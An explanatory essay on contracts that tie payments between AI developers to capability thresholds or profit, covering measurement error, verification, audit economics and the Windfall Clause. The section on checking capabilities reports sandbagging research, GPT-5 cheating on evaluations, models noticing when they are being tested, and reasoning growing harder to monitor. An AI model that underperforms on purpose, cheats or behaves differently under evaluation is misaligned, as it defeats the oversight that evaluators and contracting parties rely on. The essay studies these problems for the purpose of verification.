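Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. A contract would have to state whether the count includes failed runs, later fine-tuning, and the compute other models used to generate training data.

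Training compute measures what went into a system, and better methods keep reducing how much a given ability requires. If the requirement halves every year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth as much compute, and never reach a threshold set at 10^26. This measure also leaves out what a better harness or more thinking time adds after training. It would make a poor trigger for a large payment but a reasonable one for a duty to test, since the only cost of a false alarm would be the test.

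### Who was first?

Suppose Alder and Birch choose a time horizon of 100 hours as their threshold. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. One honest tester puts Alder's horizon today at 25 hours, so Alder needs two doublings and should cross the threshold in about 7.2 months. Another honest tester, using different tasks, puts it at 50 hours, so Alder should cross in about 3.6 months.

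In general, if two measurements differ by a factor of k, the crossing dates they imply differ by

3.6 × log₂(k) months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about 4.3 months. Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 spans 13 months in total.

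Rivals may well be closer than that. On the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within 68 days. If Birch's measured crossing comes two months after Alder's and the measurements could be wrong by 3.6 months, the arbitrators cannot reliably name a winner. As a rough guide, if each estimated date has an independent error with a standard deviation of two months, a measured two-month lead will be in the wrong company's favor about one time in four.

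Testing both companies' models on the same tasks helps, because an error that shifts both horizons equally doesn't change their order, but the measured lead still depends on which tasks are used. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's before METR changed its task set and 1.5 times as long afterwards. At the recent rate of progress, that change cut Anthropic's lead from 3.8 months to 2.1 months, even though both models stayed the same.

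### Ties, shared wins and the size of the lead

The simplest remedy is a tie rule. If both companies cross the threshold within, say, four months of each other, neither owes the other anything. This fits the purpose of the deal, because a company that finishes three weeks behind has usually lost little and has little need for insurance. But the rule creates a new cutoff to dispute. If Alder's measured lead were four months and one day, it would owe the full 10%, so it would have a strong reason to argue that the lead was two days shorter.

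A shared win is better suited to a pool with several members. Every company that crosses the threshold within the window counts as a winner and contributes to a payment for those that did not. A third company that joined the contract could then collect even if Alder and Birch tied. Someone still has to decide which companies crossed within the window.

The payment could also grow with the lead. Alder might pay 10% of profit for a lead of a year or more, 5% for six months, and nothing for a tie. A dating error of 3.6 months would then change the rate by three percentage points, whereas under the original terms it could reverse who pays whom. This looks like the best of the three options, though it gives Birch a reason to delay its official test so that Alder's lead looks longer. The companies could address this by testing both systems on fixed dates and measuring the gap in capability. They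 would need a rule for converting that gap into months, and the result would depend on the rate of progress they assume.

### Lump sums and percentages

Under a step schedule, a developer pays a lump sum when it crosses the threshold. Suppose crossing is worth 30 to Alder and the lump sum is 40. Alder would lose 10 by crossing openly, so it will either keep its systems just below the threshold or cross secretly. Under a slope schedule that takes 20% of the value, Alder would pay 6 and keep 24, so it would have no reason to stop short of the threshold.

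The slope may also raise more money. If crossing is equally likely to be worth 30, 100 or 400, the lump sum collects nothing in the first case and 40 in each of the others, an average of about 27. The slope collects 6, 20 and 80, an average of about 35. The slope still discourages some worthwhile work. If Alder has to spend another 26 to reach a capability worth 30, it gains 4 without the contract but loses 2 with the slope. Letting Alder deduct its costs before it pays would fix this, but would lead to arguments about what counts as a cost.

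Although the payment in Alder and Birch's deal is a percentage, it jumps when Alder passes the test, because Alder then owes 10% of all its profit, including profit from products it already sells. If Alder earns 100 a year and the new system would add 8, passing leaves it with 90% of 108, or 97.2, so it would be better off failing. The parties can fix this by applying the 10% only to profit above what Alder earned before the test.

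It makes sense to use a capability test to determine whether a payment starts, and a financial measure such as profit to determine how large it is. Making the payment rise with capability would avoid the need for a profit figure, but it would require a scale whose units mean the same thing throughout. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. Starting a payment at a threshold requires only a reliable test of whether a system is above it.

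Several small steps can approximate a payment that rises gradually with capability. If Alder owed 10 at each of four successive thresholds, it would never owe 40 at once. This requires more tests, and a developer still has a reason to avoid crossing any threshold that is worth less than 10 to it to cross.

### When crossing releases a party from payment

In some contracts, crossing the threshold ends an obligation. OpenAI's former AGI clause with Microsoft was partly of this kind. The developer then wants to claim that it has crossed the threshold as early as it can. Suppose Alder pays an investor 10 a month until its system reaches a 100-hour horizon. If Alder can choose a set of tasks on which its measured horizon doubles, its payments end 3.6 months sooner and it saves 36. Alder would also want the harness that gives 99.9%, while the investor would want the one that gives 62.7%.

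The drafting has to account for whether crossing the threshold costs the developer money or saves it money. If it costs money, the other party needs the right to demand a test, because the developer will not volunteer for one. If it saves money, the developer should have to prove that its system has crossed, perhaps by passing twice, with two testers, on the stricter of two test harnesses. Using a single threshold for both purposes would be risky, because a developer might argue that its system has crossed it for one payment but not for another, and a vague definition would make that easier to argue.

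### What drug-company milestones show

For decades, drug companies have tied payments to milestones that resemble capability thresholds. A company buying a smaller firm often pays part of the price upfront and promises more if the firm's drug passes a trial or wins approval. This lets the two companies make a deal even when they disagree about the drug's chances.

Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019 partly with *contingent value rights*, tradable promises that would each pay $9 if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three of a set of Celgene treatments by set dates. The FDA approved two in time. It approved the third, a cell therapy for lymphoma, on 5 February 2021, 36 days after the 31 December deadline, so the rights, worth up to about $6.4 billion, lapsed. The holders' trustee sued, alleging that Bristol-Myers Squibb had not tried hard enough to meet the deadline.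 The company denied this.

The problem was that the payment fell from its full amount to zero at the deadline. On the last day, a short delay was worth $6.4 billion to the company that controlled much of the work. Nobody disputed what would trigger the payment or whether the FDA had done it. Had the payment instead shrunk by 1% for each day of delay, the holders would have received $5.76 per right, and a day's delay would have saved the company about $64 million. An AI contract with a fixed deadline would create the same temptation to delay, and there would be no equivalent of the FDA. A drug company wants approval anyway because it can't sell the drug without it, but an AI developer can often sell or use a system that has never taken the contract's test.

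### Promises to make an effort

To stop a buyer from letting a milestone slip, the seller usually asks it to promise "commercially reasonable efforts". Such clauses come in two main forms. An *outward-facing* clause compares the buyer's efforts with those of similar companies, and an *inward-facing* clause compares them with its efforts on its own similar products.

Alexion accepted an outward-facing clause when it bought Syntimmune, the developer of an antibody treatment, in 2018. AstraZeneca later bought Alexion, and the combined company dropped the antibody, partly to find savings after the merger. In September 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Alexion had broken its promise. The court did not accept that the search for merger savings would have led a typical company in the same position to drop the drug. Sellers can also lose under outward-facing clauses. Cephalon had given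 up on a drug for a rare disease of the oesophagus, and earlier in 2024 the same court ruled in its favour because the sellers had not shown that similar companies would have carried on.

Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion more if milestones were met. It gave an inward-facing promise to treat the Auris robot like one of its own priority devices. It then made the robot compete with an in-house project and later combined the two. The Court of Chancery awarded the sellers more than $1 billion in September 2024.

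In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that decision but reversed it on one milestone. That milestone required a particular kind of FDA clearance, and the FDA later required the robot to go through a different process. The lower court had read the new process into the milestone. The Supreme Court refused to do so because the parties could have foreseen such a change and written a term for it. By the same reasoning, two AI developers who name one version of a benchmark shouldn't count on a court to substitute the next version when the first goes out of use.

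The inward-facing form would probably suit AI developers better. Very few companies work at the frontier and they keep their plans secret, so a court would struggle to establish what a similar company would have done. It could at least order Alder to produce records of the computing power and staff it gave its other projects.

But AI developers should think hard before promising to try to reach a capability. If Alder's safety team wanted to stop training a system that had started to behave dangerously, Birch could argue that stopping was a breach. An exception for safety would help, though it would also give Alder an excuse whenever it wanted to avoid a payment. Alder could avoid most of this conflict by promising only to submit its strongest system for testing every three months, whether or not it is trying to build a stronger one.

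## Checking who has crossed a capability threshold

Suppose Alder submits a system for testing every three months, as promised, and none reaches the threshold. Birch may suspect that Alder has a stronger system it did not submit, or that a submitted system could have scored higher. If the tester instead finds that Alder has crossed the threshold, Alder may object that the tester had no authority to decide. The contract therefore has to address whether a system exists, whether it has the ability the threshold describes, and who has the authority to decide.

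### Does the system exist?

A developer's strongest system is often unreleased. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unnamed "Model 2". Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and not open to the public, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a model codenamed DERWENT without disclosing which company made it, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

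Public rankings are little help with unreleased models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Data on Anthropic's internal models make it hard to believe that the company's progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, but Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at its public models could argue exactly that.

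The least demanding form of access is notice. Alder could promise to tell the tester within fourteen days whenever its staff start using a new model in their own work. This would add little work, since a careful developer keeps such records anyway. Anthropic's report, for example, describes a review process for models before internal deployment. But Alder could secretly break the promise, so the tester also needs a way to detect undeclared models.

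Most of the thinking about how to check capability thresholds concerns states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats checking a developer's declared uses of computing power separately from finding undeclared ones. For declared uses, a checker confirms that a model and its outputs came from the process the developer described, and that the evaluation results are genuine. For undeclared uses, the checker accounts for all the activity in known data centres and then looks for hidden data centres.

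The accounting between two companies would be fairly ordinary. If Alder's cloud supplier billed it for 100 units of computing and its declared training runs, experiments and customer traffic add up to 70, the tester can ask about the other 30. Hidden data centres are probably less of a worry than between states, because most companies buy or rent their chips from suppliers that keep their own records. But even complete computing records wouldn't show how good the resulting model is.

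People inside the company can fill some of that gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It suggests holding interviews in neutral places and offering whistleblowers protection such as asylum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using international interviews mainly to spot-check what a country has reported. It notes that data centres also depend on many non-researchers, including cooling technicians and hardware vendors.

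According to the same proposal, whistleblowers would come forward because states would sign such an agreement only when many people were worried about AI. That reasoning doesn't apply well to Alder and Birch. Alder's engineers may own shares in Alder, and a payment to Birch would cost them money. The engineer who left Alder with news of its practice scores couldn't prove anything because of a confidentiality agreement. The contract should at least release staff from confidentiality when they report to the tester, and it might pay them a reward.

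Verifiers can already use notice, billing records and interviews, and METR's investigation of Anthropic is an example of deep access. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided: data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. However, Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and no payment depended on the result.

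The hardware methods are still proposals. One would use functions built into AI chips, though insecure chips might need replacing. Another would use separate, physically secured chips to check declared work, and would compare the declared total with an estimate from power meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes an AI system that would examine confidential data and pass on only a non-sensitive result. In June 2025, it estimated that such a system was one to four years away. This would suit two rivals like Alder and Birch, because Birch could learn whether Alder had crossed the threshold without learning how, which Alder wants to keep secret.

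### Can it do what the threshold requires?

Even when the tester has the right system, the developer can influence the score. Alder wants a low score if passing means paying Birch, and a high one if passing ends a debt. In most public testing, developers have wanted high scores to impress customers, so testers' safeguards against inflated scores may not do much against deflated ones.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. The law firm CMS, summarising an AISI report in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), writes that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that AISI had found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. This is less reassuring to Birch than to people who worry about rogue AI, because Birch's concern is that Alder would instruct the model to sandbag. Detecting sandbagging is still a research problem. In December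 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that evaluated ten detection methods.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, before the model's release. OpenAI answered a checklist about how it had built and handled the model, and an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, and it also found many cases of the model cheating. These checks depend on the developer answering the checklist honestly and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing.

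Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what a model can do. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A reviewer who reads the reasoning may therefore miss more of the model's capabilities.

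Models also recognise tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. This need not change a score, but Anthropic's audits suggest that it sometimes changes what the model does. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice it made (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The share was 36% for Opus 5.5.

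cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is or which way it pushes. For a payment contract, the direction matters as much as the size. These were also audits of behaviour rather than ability, so nobody should subtract 43% of anything from a capability score.

When the developer wants a high score, the main worry is cheating. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review them. AISI treats the amount of cheating its monitor detects as a lower bound on the true amount. An arbitrator could reasonably insist that human reviewers examine every run that put the system over the threshold.

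Kinniment and colleagues stress in their November 2026 account that capability would be getting harder to measure even if every developer were honest. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. According to Newsroom America, its November update included more work that calls for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people. Developers can train models most easily on tasks that are graded automatically, so a test made up only of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' capability.

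The two incentives call for different testing rights. If Alder wants a low score, the tester should be able to work on the system itself to bring out its best performance, and to see what Alder's staff use it for. If they delegate chemistry research to it, for example, Alder will struggle to argue that it can't do chemistry. If Alder wants a high score, the tester needs problems that Alder has never seen.

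### Who decides?

The developer's own board is the obvious choice to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, because it can act in a day and see everything. Its weak point is independence, and recent events at Anthropic show that the decision can be difficult even for a board with no debt at stake. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models judged their effect on the company's research to be "in line with current trends". Ten weeks later, Anthropic declared that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

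In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the change through Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. The filing of 10 November bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A system card dated the day before states that the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. But if a payment had depended on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, each side could have cited an official document.

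Acting on expectations is sensible for safety, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But expectations would be a poor basis for a payment. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them. Outsiders could not check such a forecast, and Alder could adjust its own forecasts to suit its finances.

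An expert panel or outside evaluator is more independent but depends on the developer for access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, which suggests that even an honest panel may need months and still end up divided.

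Confidentiality would be harder to handle between rivals. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. Birch, as another AI developer, would have to accept a ruling that cost it billions without seeing the main evidence, unless its lawyers were allowed to see it on condition that they kept it from Birch's engineers.

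The panel's independence also depends on who supports it. METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and computing tokens. This doesn't show that its findings are biased, and its review of Anthropic was hardly flattering. But an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep working is in a difficult position if its findings can also require that company to pay. Alder and Birch could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund in advance and requiring in the contract that the panel be given access. The idea of an expert panel has some support. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on one in 2025, and the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested one for states.

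Courts are harder to capture and can order a company to hand over documents, but they are slow. In the dispute between Johnson & Johnson and the sellers of Auris Health, the appeal alone took about sixteen months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about twentyfold in that time, and it might become much harder to make the developer pay. Arbitration panels can move faster, sit in private and include people who understand the tests, but they usually have less power over outsiders such as a cloud supplier. They seem better suited to ruling on whether the tester followed the agreed procedure than to running the test again.

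To avoid appointing someone to check, a contract could use a published ranking or a prediction market about which company will pass the threshold first. These update quickly, but only insiders know about unreleased systems, and they may trade on what they know. News reports are no better as a standard. AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is fair for readers but omits METR's wide margin of uncertainty.

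Companies also have a reason to manipulate an index once enough money depends on it. Libor, an interest rate that once set the payments on trillions of dollars of contracts, was based on estimates that banks submitted, and several banks skewed theirs to profit from those contracts. Alder would be tempted to move a thinly traded prediction market if spending ten million dollars on it could save a billion.

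### Checking only the reports that save money

Testing every system every quarter would cost a lot and expose many secrets. Robert Townsend showed in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) how parties can check less often. In his setting, one party knows how well a project turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for an inspection. The second party can accept a report of a good outcome, because the first then pays the full amount, and needs to inspect only when a report would lower the payment. The resulting contract resembles ordinary debt, where a lender leaves a borrower alone until the borrower can't pay.

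Alder owes money if it has crossed the threshold, so Birch can believe Alder when it admits crossing. When Alder denies crossing, the tester checks with probability q. Suppose the payment is 40, a test costs 2, and a company that the tester catches lying owes a penalty of 60 on top of the payment.

If Alder has crossed and admits it, it pays 40. If it lies, it pays 100 with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages 100q. Honesty is cheaper when q is above 0.4. For any payment P and penalty F, the condition is

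q ≥ P / (P + F).

Testing 40% of denials costs an average of 0.8 per denial, instead of 2 for testing them all. Townsend noted that random checks like these can cost less than checking every report of a bad outcome. Raising the penalty to 360 would reduce the necessary testing rate to 10%. But American and English courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm, and Alder may not have the money to pay it.

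The testing rate q depends only on the ratio between penalty and payment, so the companies can write the penalty as a percentage of profit too. A developer that admits crossing the threshold would pay 10% of its profit, and one that the tester catches would pay 25%. This gives the same 40% testing rate whether the profit is small or large.

The calculation assumes that a test always finds a concealed crossing. If it does so with probability d, the condition becomes

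q ≥ P / (d · (P + F)).

With the original numbers, the tester must check 50% of denials if the test catches 80% of concealed crossings, and 80% of denials if it catches half. If the test catches less than 40%, Alder does better by lying even when the tester checks every denial. The findings on sandbagging and test awareness therefore matter more than the price of a test, because more tests of the same kind won't remove the incentive to lie if the tester can't find the system or bring out its ability.

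Tests can also produce false alarms. Suppose Alder has not crossed the threshold and honestly says so, but a test still has a 5% chance of finding that it has. At a testing rate of 50%, each truthful denial would cost Alder an average of 2.5 in wrongful payments and penalties, which is more than the tests themselves cost. A second test before any penalty would help if the errors in the two tests were reasonably independent.

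Birch also has to keep paying for the tests. If they work, Alder tells the truth and the tester finds no false reports, so after a year or two Birch may decide to save the money. Alder can then start lying. The companies should pay for several years of tests at the start and let the tester choose the test dates at random.

When crossing ends a debt, as in Alder's deal with the investor, Alder saves money by reporting that it has crossed, so the investor needs to check those reports instead of denials. Alder would make such a report only once or a few times, so the investor can afford a full test each time. Denials, by contrast, come every quarter, so there could be twenty over five years, and testing 40% of them would take eight tests and cost 16.

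### Reporting what no court can see

Sometimes both companies know whether a threshold has been crossed, but neither can prove it to the arbitrators. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that companies in this position can still write a good contract. They can set up a game in which each makes a report and both do best by being honest. They don't have to describe every possible outcome in advance, as long as they can foresee what the outcomes might be worth to them.

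One version builds on an earlier design by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. Suppose a block of computing time is worth 100 to Alder if it has a working chemist system and 20 if it doesn't. Alder first reports whether it has crossed the threshold. If it says yes, it pays Birch 40. If it says no, Birch may accept the answer or challenge it.

After a challenge, Alder pays a fine of 100, and the arbitrators offer it the computing time for 60. If Alder buys, its fine goes to Birch. If Alder refuses, Birch also pays a fine of 100, and both fines go to a charity.

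If Alder has crossed the threshold and lied about it, it would buy the time to gain 40, but it would still lose 60 in total, compared with 40 for telling the truth. Birch would challenge the lie to collect the fine. If Alder has not crossed, it would refuse the time and a challenge would cost Birch 100, so Birch would not challenge. Both therefore act honestly, and neither pays a fine. The arbitrators never have to inspect the system, because Alder's willingness to buy the time shows whether it has crossed.

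Oliver Hart and John Moore set out the main reply in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The scheme relies on a punishment that both companies would want to cancel. Suppose Birch makes a false challenge and Alder refuses the computing time. The two companies must now give a total of 200 to charity, but they could agree to cancel the contract and keep the money. If they split it evenly, the false challenge costs Birch nothing. If Birch is the tougher negotiator and takes 120, it makes a profit of 20 at honest Alder's expense. Once Birch expects this, the threat of punishment no longer deters it from making a false challenge.

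Maskin and Tirole anticipated part of the objection. They argued that their result survives renegotiation if the parties are risk-averse, and they doubted that it makes sense to assume that parties are very rational but can't bind themselves. Alder and Birch could try to bind themselves by paying the fines to an outsider in advance, but they could probably still bribe or sue the outsider to get the money back.

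In practice, Birch usually doesn't know what Alder has. The game works only if both sides can see the truth, and a rival can't see an unreleased system. People may also react more emotionally than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments, Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found that large fines led people to retaliate even against justified challenges (*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, 2021). Birch might also hesitate to challenge Alder if Alder could soon control technology that Birch depends on.

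### What can be checked now

Checking who has crossed a threshold is easiest when the system is public and the test is fixed. It gets harder the more the trigger depends on unreleased systems and broad claims about research.

| Trigger | Who could check it now | Time and cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute passes a stated total | An auditor with the developer's and cloud supplier's records | Mostly ordinary accounting | Reveals little about ability |
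| A public model passes a named version of a test | An independent tester | Days or weeks, and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars | Models outgrow the test |
| A public model reaches a stated time horizon | A specialist such as METR | At least one to two weeks, about 1,000 runs and human review | Unreliable near the top of the range |
| An unreleased model passes a test | A tester with a contractual right of access | The same test, plus continuing access to records and staff | The developer may hide the model |
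| AI doubles the pace of research | Investigators with deep access | Months of work on confidential data | The answer may remain a wide range |

Testers can't cut the number of runs much without making the result depend on luck. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about another third. A tester who used only a dozen tasks could easily pass or fail the same model depending on which dozen they picked. Even so, a few weeks of testing costs almost nothing next to a payment worth 10% of a leading developer's profit, and the greater burden is letting outsiders see the company's secrets.

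A reasonable compromise for Alder and Birch is to test each model when it goes on sale and, if it passes, backdate the threshold crossing to the day Alder's staff first used the model in their own work. Alder would then gain much less by keeping a finished system private, and the tester would need to find one dated record instead of searching the whole company. This would not cover systems that Alder never sells, so the contract would still need quarterly reports and random checks for them.

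## Tying payments to the size of AI-driven profit or output

In Alder and Birch's contract, a capability test determines who pays, and the winner's profit determines how much. But profit can legitimately be defined in several ways, and a company that owes 10% of it will prefer the definition that gives the smallest figure. O'Keefe and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote the Windfall Clause, which has no capability test and relies entirely on an output trigger.

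### The Windfall Clause in detail

The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning a windfall, or is trying to. The other party, which the clause calls the *distributor*, is an outside body that spends the money. Each year the signatory calculates its profit before income taxes, including the profits of all the companies it controls. It then divides this by *gross world product*, the total output of all countries that year, as estimated by an agreed body such as the World Bank.

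The clause measures profit against world output because a fixed sum would become less significant as the economy grew. A profit of $1 trillion would be astonishing today but much less so in an economy ten times as large, and AI might produce that kind of growth. The clause applies whether or not the profit came from AI. An oil company that signed would owe money on the same terms, which seems odd but avoids the very difficult task of measuring how much of a company's profit came from AI.

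The *windfall function* is the clause's payment schedule. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly its present size.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share owed on this slice | The slice in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | First $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | Next $1.08 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | Next $10.8 trillion |
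| Above 10% | 50% | Everything above $12 trillion |

Each rate applies only to its own slice, as with income tax. A firm that earned $300 billion would owe 1% of the $180 billion above the first threshold, or $1.8 billion. For a profit P between 1% and 10% of world output W, the payment works out as

0.2 × P − 0.00191 × W.

A firm with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would therefore owe about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit. At $12 trillion, it would owe $2.17 trillion, or 18%. The amount owed never jumps, so a firm that earns more always keeps more.

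The 1% share raises little money, but a firm that has paid it for several years will struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. Whoever distributes the money also gets some practice before the sums become enormous.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost a firm little. They imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when it would owe $488 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

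The expected cost is low mostly because the payments start so far in the future. If they began after ten years instead of 41, the expected cost would be about $17 billion, or 26 times as much. A board that expected transformative AI within a decade would expect the promise to cost much more, even if it still put the company's chance of a windfall at 1%.

### How close companies are to owing anything

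In 2018 Saudi Aramco was the only company in the world that earned enough to reach the 1% slice. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has since reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At that rate it would earn $310 billion a year, about 0.26% of world output, and would owe roughly $1.9 billion if it had signed. Its operating income would have to grow about fourfold to reach the 20% slice. It rose by 115% over the past year, so two more years at that pace would be enough, though growth like that rarely lasts.

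Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to the first threshold, and the definition of profit could determine which side it falls on. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives operating income of $40.6 billion for the third quarter, up 30%. But Alphabet also lost $8.7 billion on shares it holds in other companies, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier, and its net income fell 24%. At that quarter's rate, its annual operating income would be $162 billion and its payment about $420 million. If the losses on shares count, as they would in income before taxes, its profit would be nearer $128 billion and its payment under $80 million.

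The specialist AI developers are much further from the first threshold. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter and remained far from profitable (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore 2026) puts the company's operating loss at more than $10.9 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's revenue had been profit, its yearly total at the third-quarter rate would have been $68 billion, well below the first threshold.

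A clause signed only by AI developers would currently produce no payments, while the company that sells them chips earns more than any of them. A contract for sharing AI gains may therefore need to include suppliers.

### Which line of the accounts?

Anthropic's third quarter shows how much the definition matters. Suppose Anthropic owed another company 10% of whichever measure the contract named.

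| Measure | Result for the quarter | A 10% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.5 billion | About $250 million |
| Operating profit | Loss of $567 million | Nothing |
| Net income | Loss of $23.3 billion | Nothing |

The adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. A creditor might well want both left out, since otherwise a developer could reduce what it owes by paying staff in shares or donating to charity. Most of the net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The charge grew because the notes had become more valuable. Payments based on net income would therefore have reflected a large loss that arose partly because investors expected Anthropic to do well.

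OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have a similar gap. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) puts the loss at $21 billion, while *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts it at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. Revenue of $13 billion and spending of $34 billion give the smaller loss, so the additional loss in the larger figure probably came from charges outside ordinary operations. Auditors can approve both figures, so Alder and Birch would have to decide themselves which one to use.

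**Revenue** is harder to shrink than profit because customers have their own records of what they paid. But if Alder sells its system through a cloud company, it may be able to arrange the sale so that it records only its cut instead of the full price. The contract should also refer to audited revenue for a finished period rather than a projection. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue, which is projected from recent sales, at about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

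The larger problem is that revenue doesn't measure ability to pay. A 10% share of OpenAI's revenue would have cost it $1 billion in a quarter when it was already losing more than $10 billion. If suppliers also owed a share, the contract would take a cut of the same dollar several times as it passed from the developer to the cloud company and then to the chip designer.

**Profit** is closer to what the parties want to share, but a company has many more ways to reduce it. The most obvious is to move profit to a sister company. O'Keefe and colleagues address this by binding the parent company and counting everything its subsidiaries earn, wherever they earn it. Paying the money to shareholders first should also fail, because a company can lawfully pay dividends only from what is left after its debts.

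It is harder to prevent a company from selling its valuable AI to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would still owe its share and would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. This works if the price reflects the AI's full value. But a company might sell early, when the technology looks promising but a court would not yet believe it will produce a windfall. If the sale price were $100 billion, the seller would owe nothing on it, because the whole amount would fall in the 0% slice.

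The progressive rates also give a company a reason to split up. One firm with $2.4 trillion of profit owes $251 billion, but two independent firms with $1.2 trillion each would owe only $21.6 billion in total. The shareholders could save about $229 billion a year by dividing the company in two and keeping shares in both halves. Spreading one very good year's profit over two years would have the same effect. A flat percentage, such as Alder and Birch's 10%, avoids both problems. A progressive contract would need to add the successor companies' profits together and probably average profit over several years.

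If Alder wins but spends everything it earns on growth, it may have little profit to share. The effect depends on how it spends the money. If Alder buys a data centre, accountants spread the cost over the years it is in use. If it rents the same capacity, the whole rent comes off this year's profit, as do research salaries. Birch could ask for a minimum payment based on revenue, or for unpaid amounts to build up with interest.

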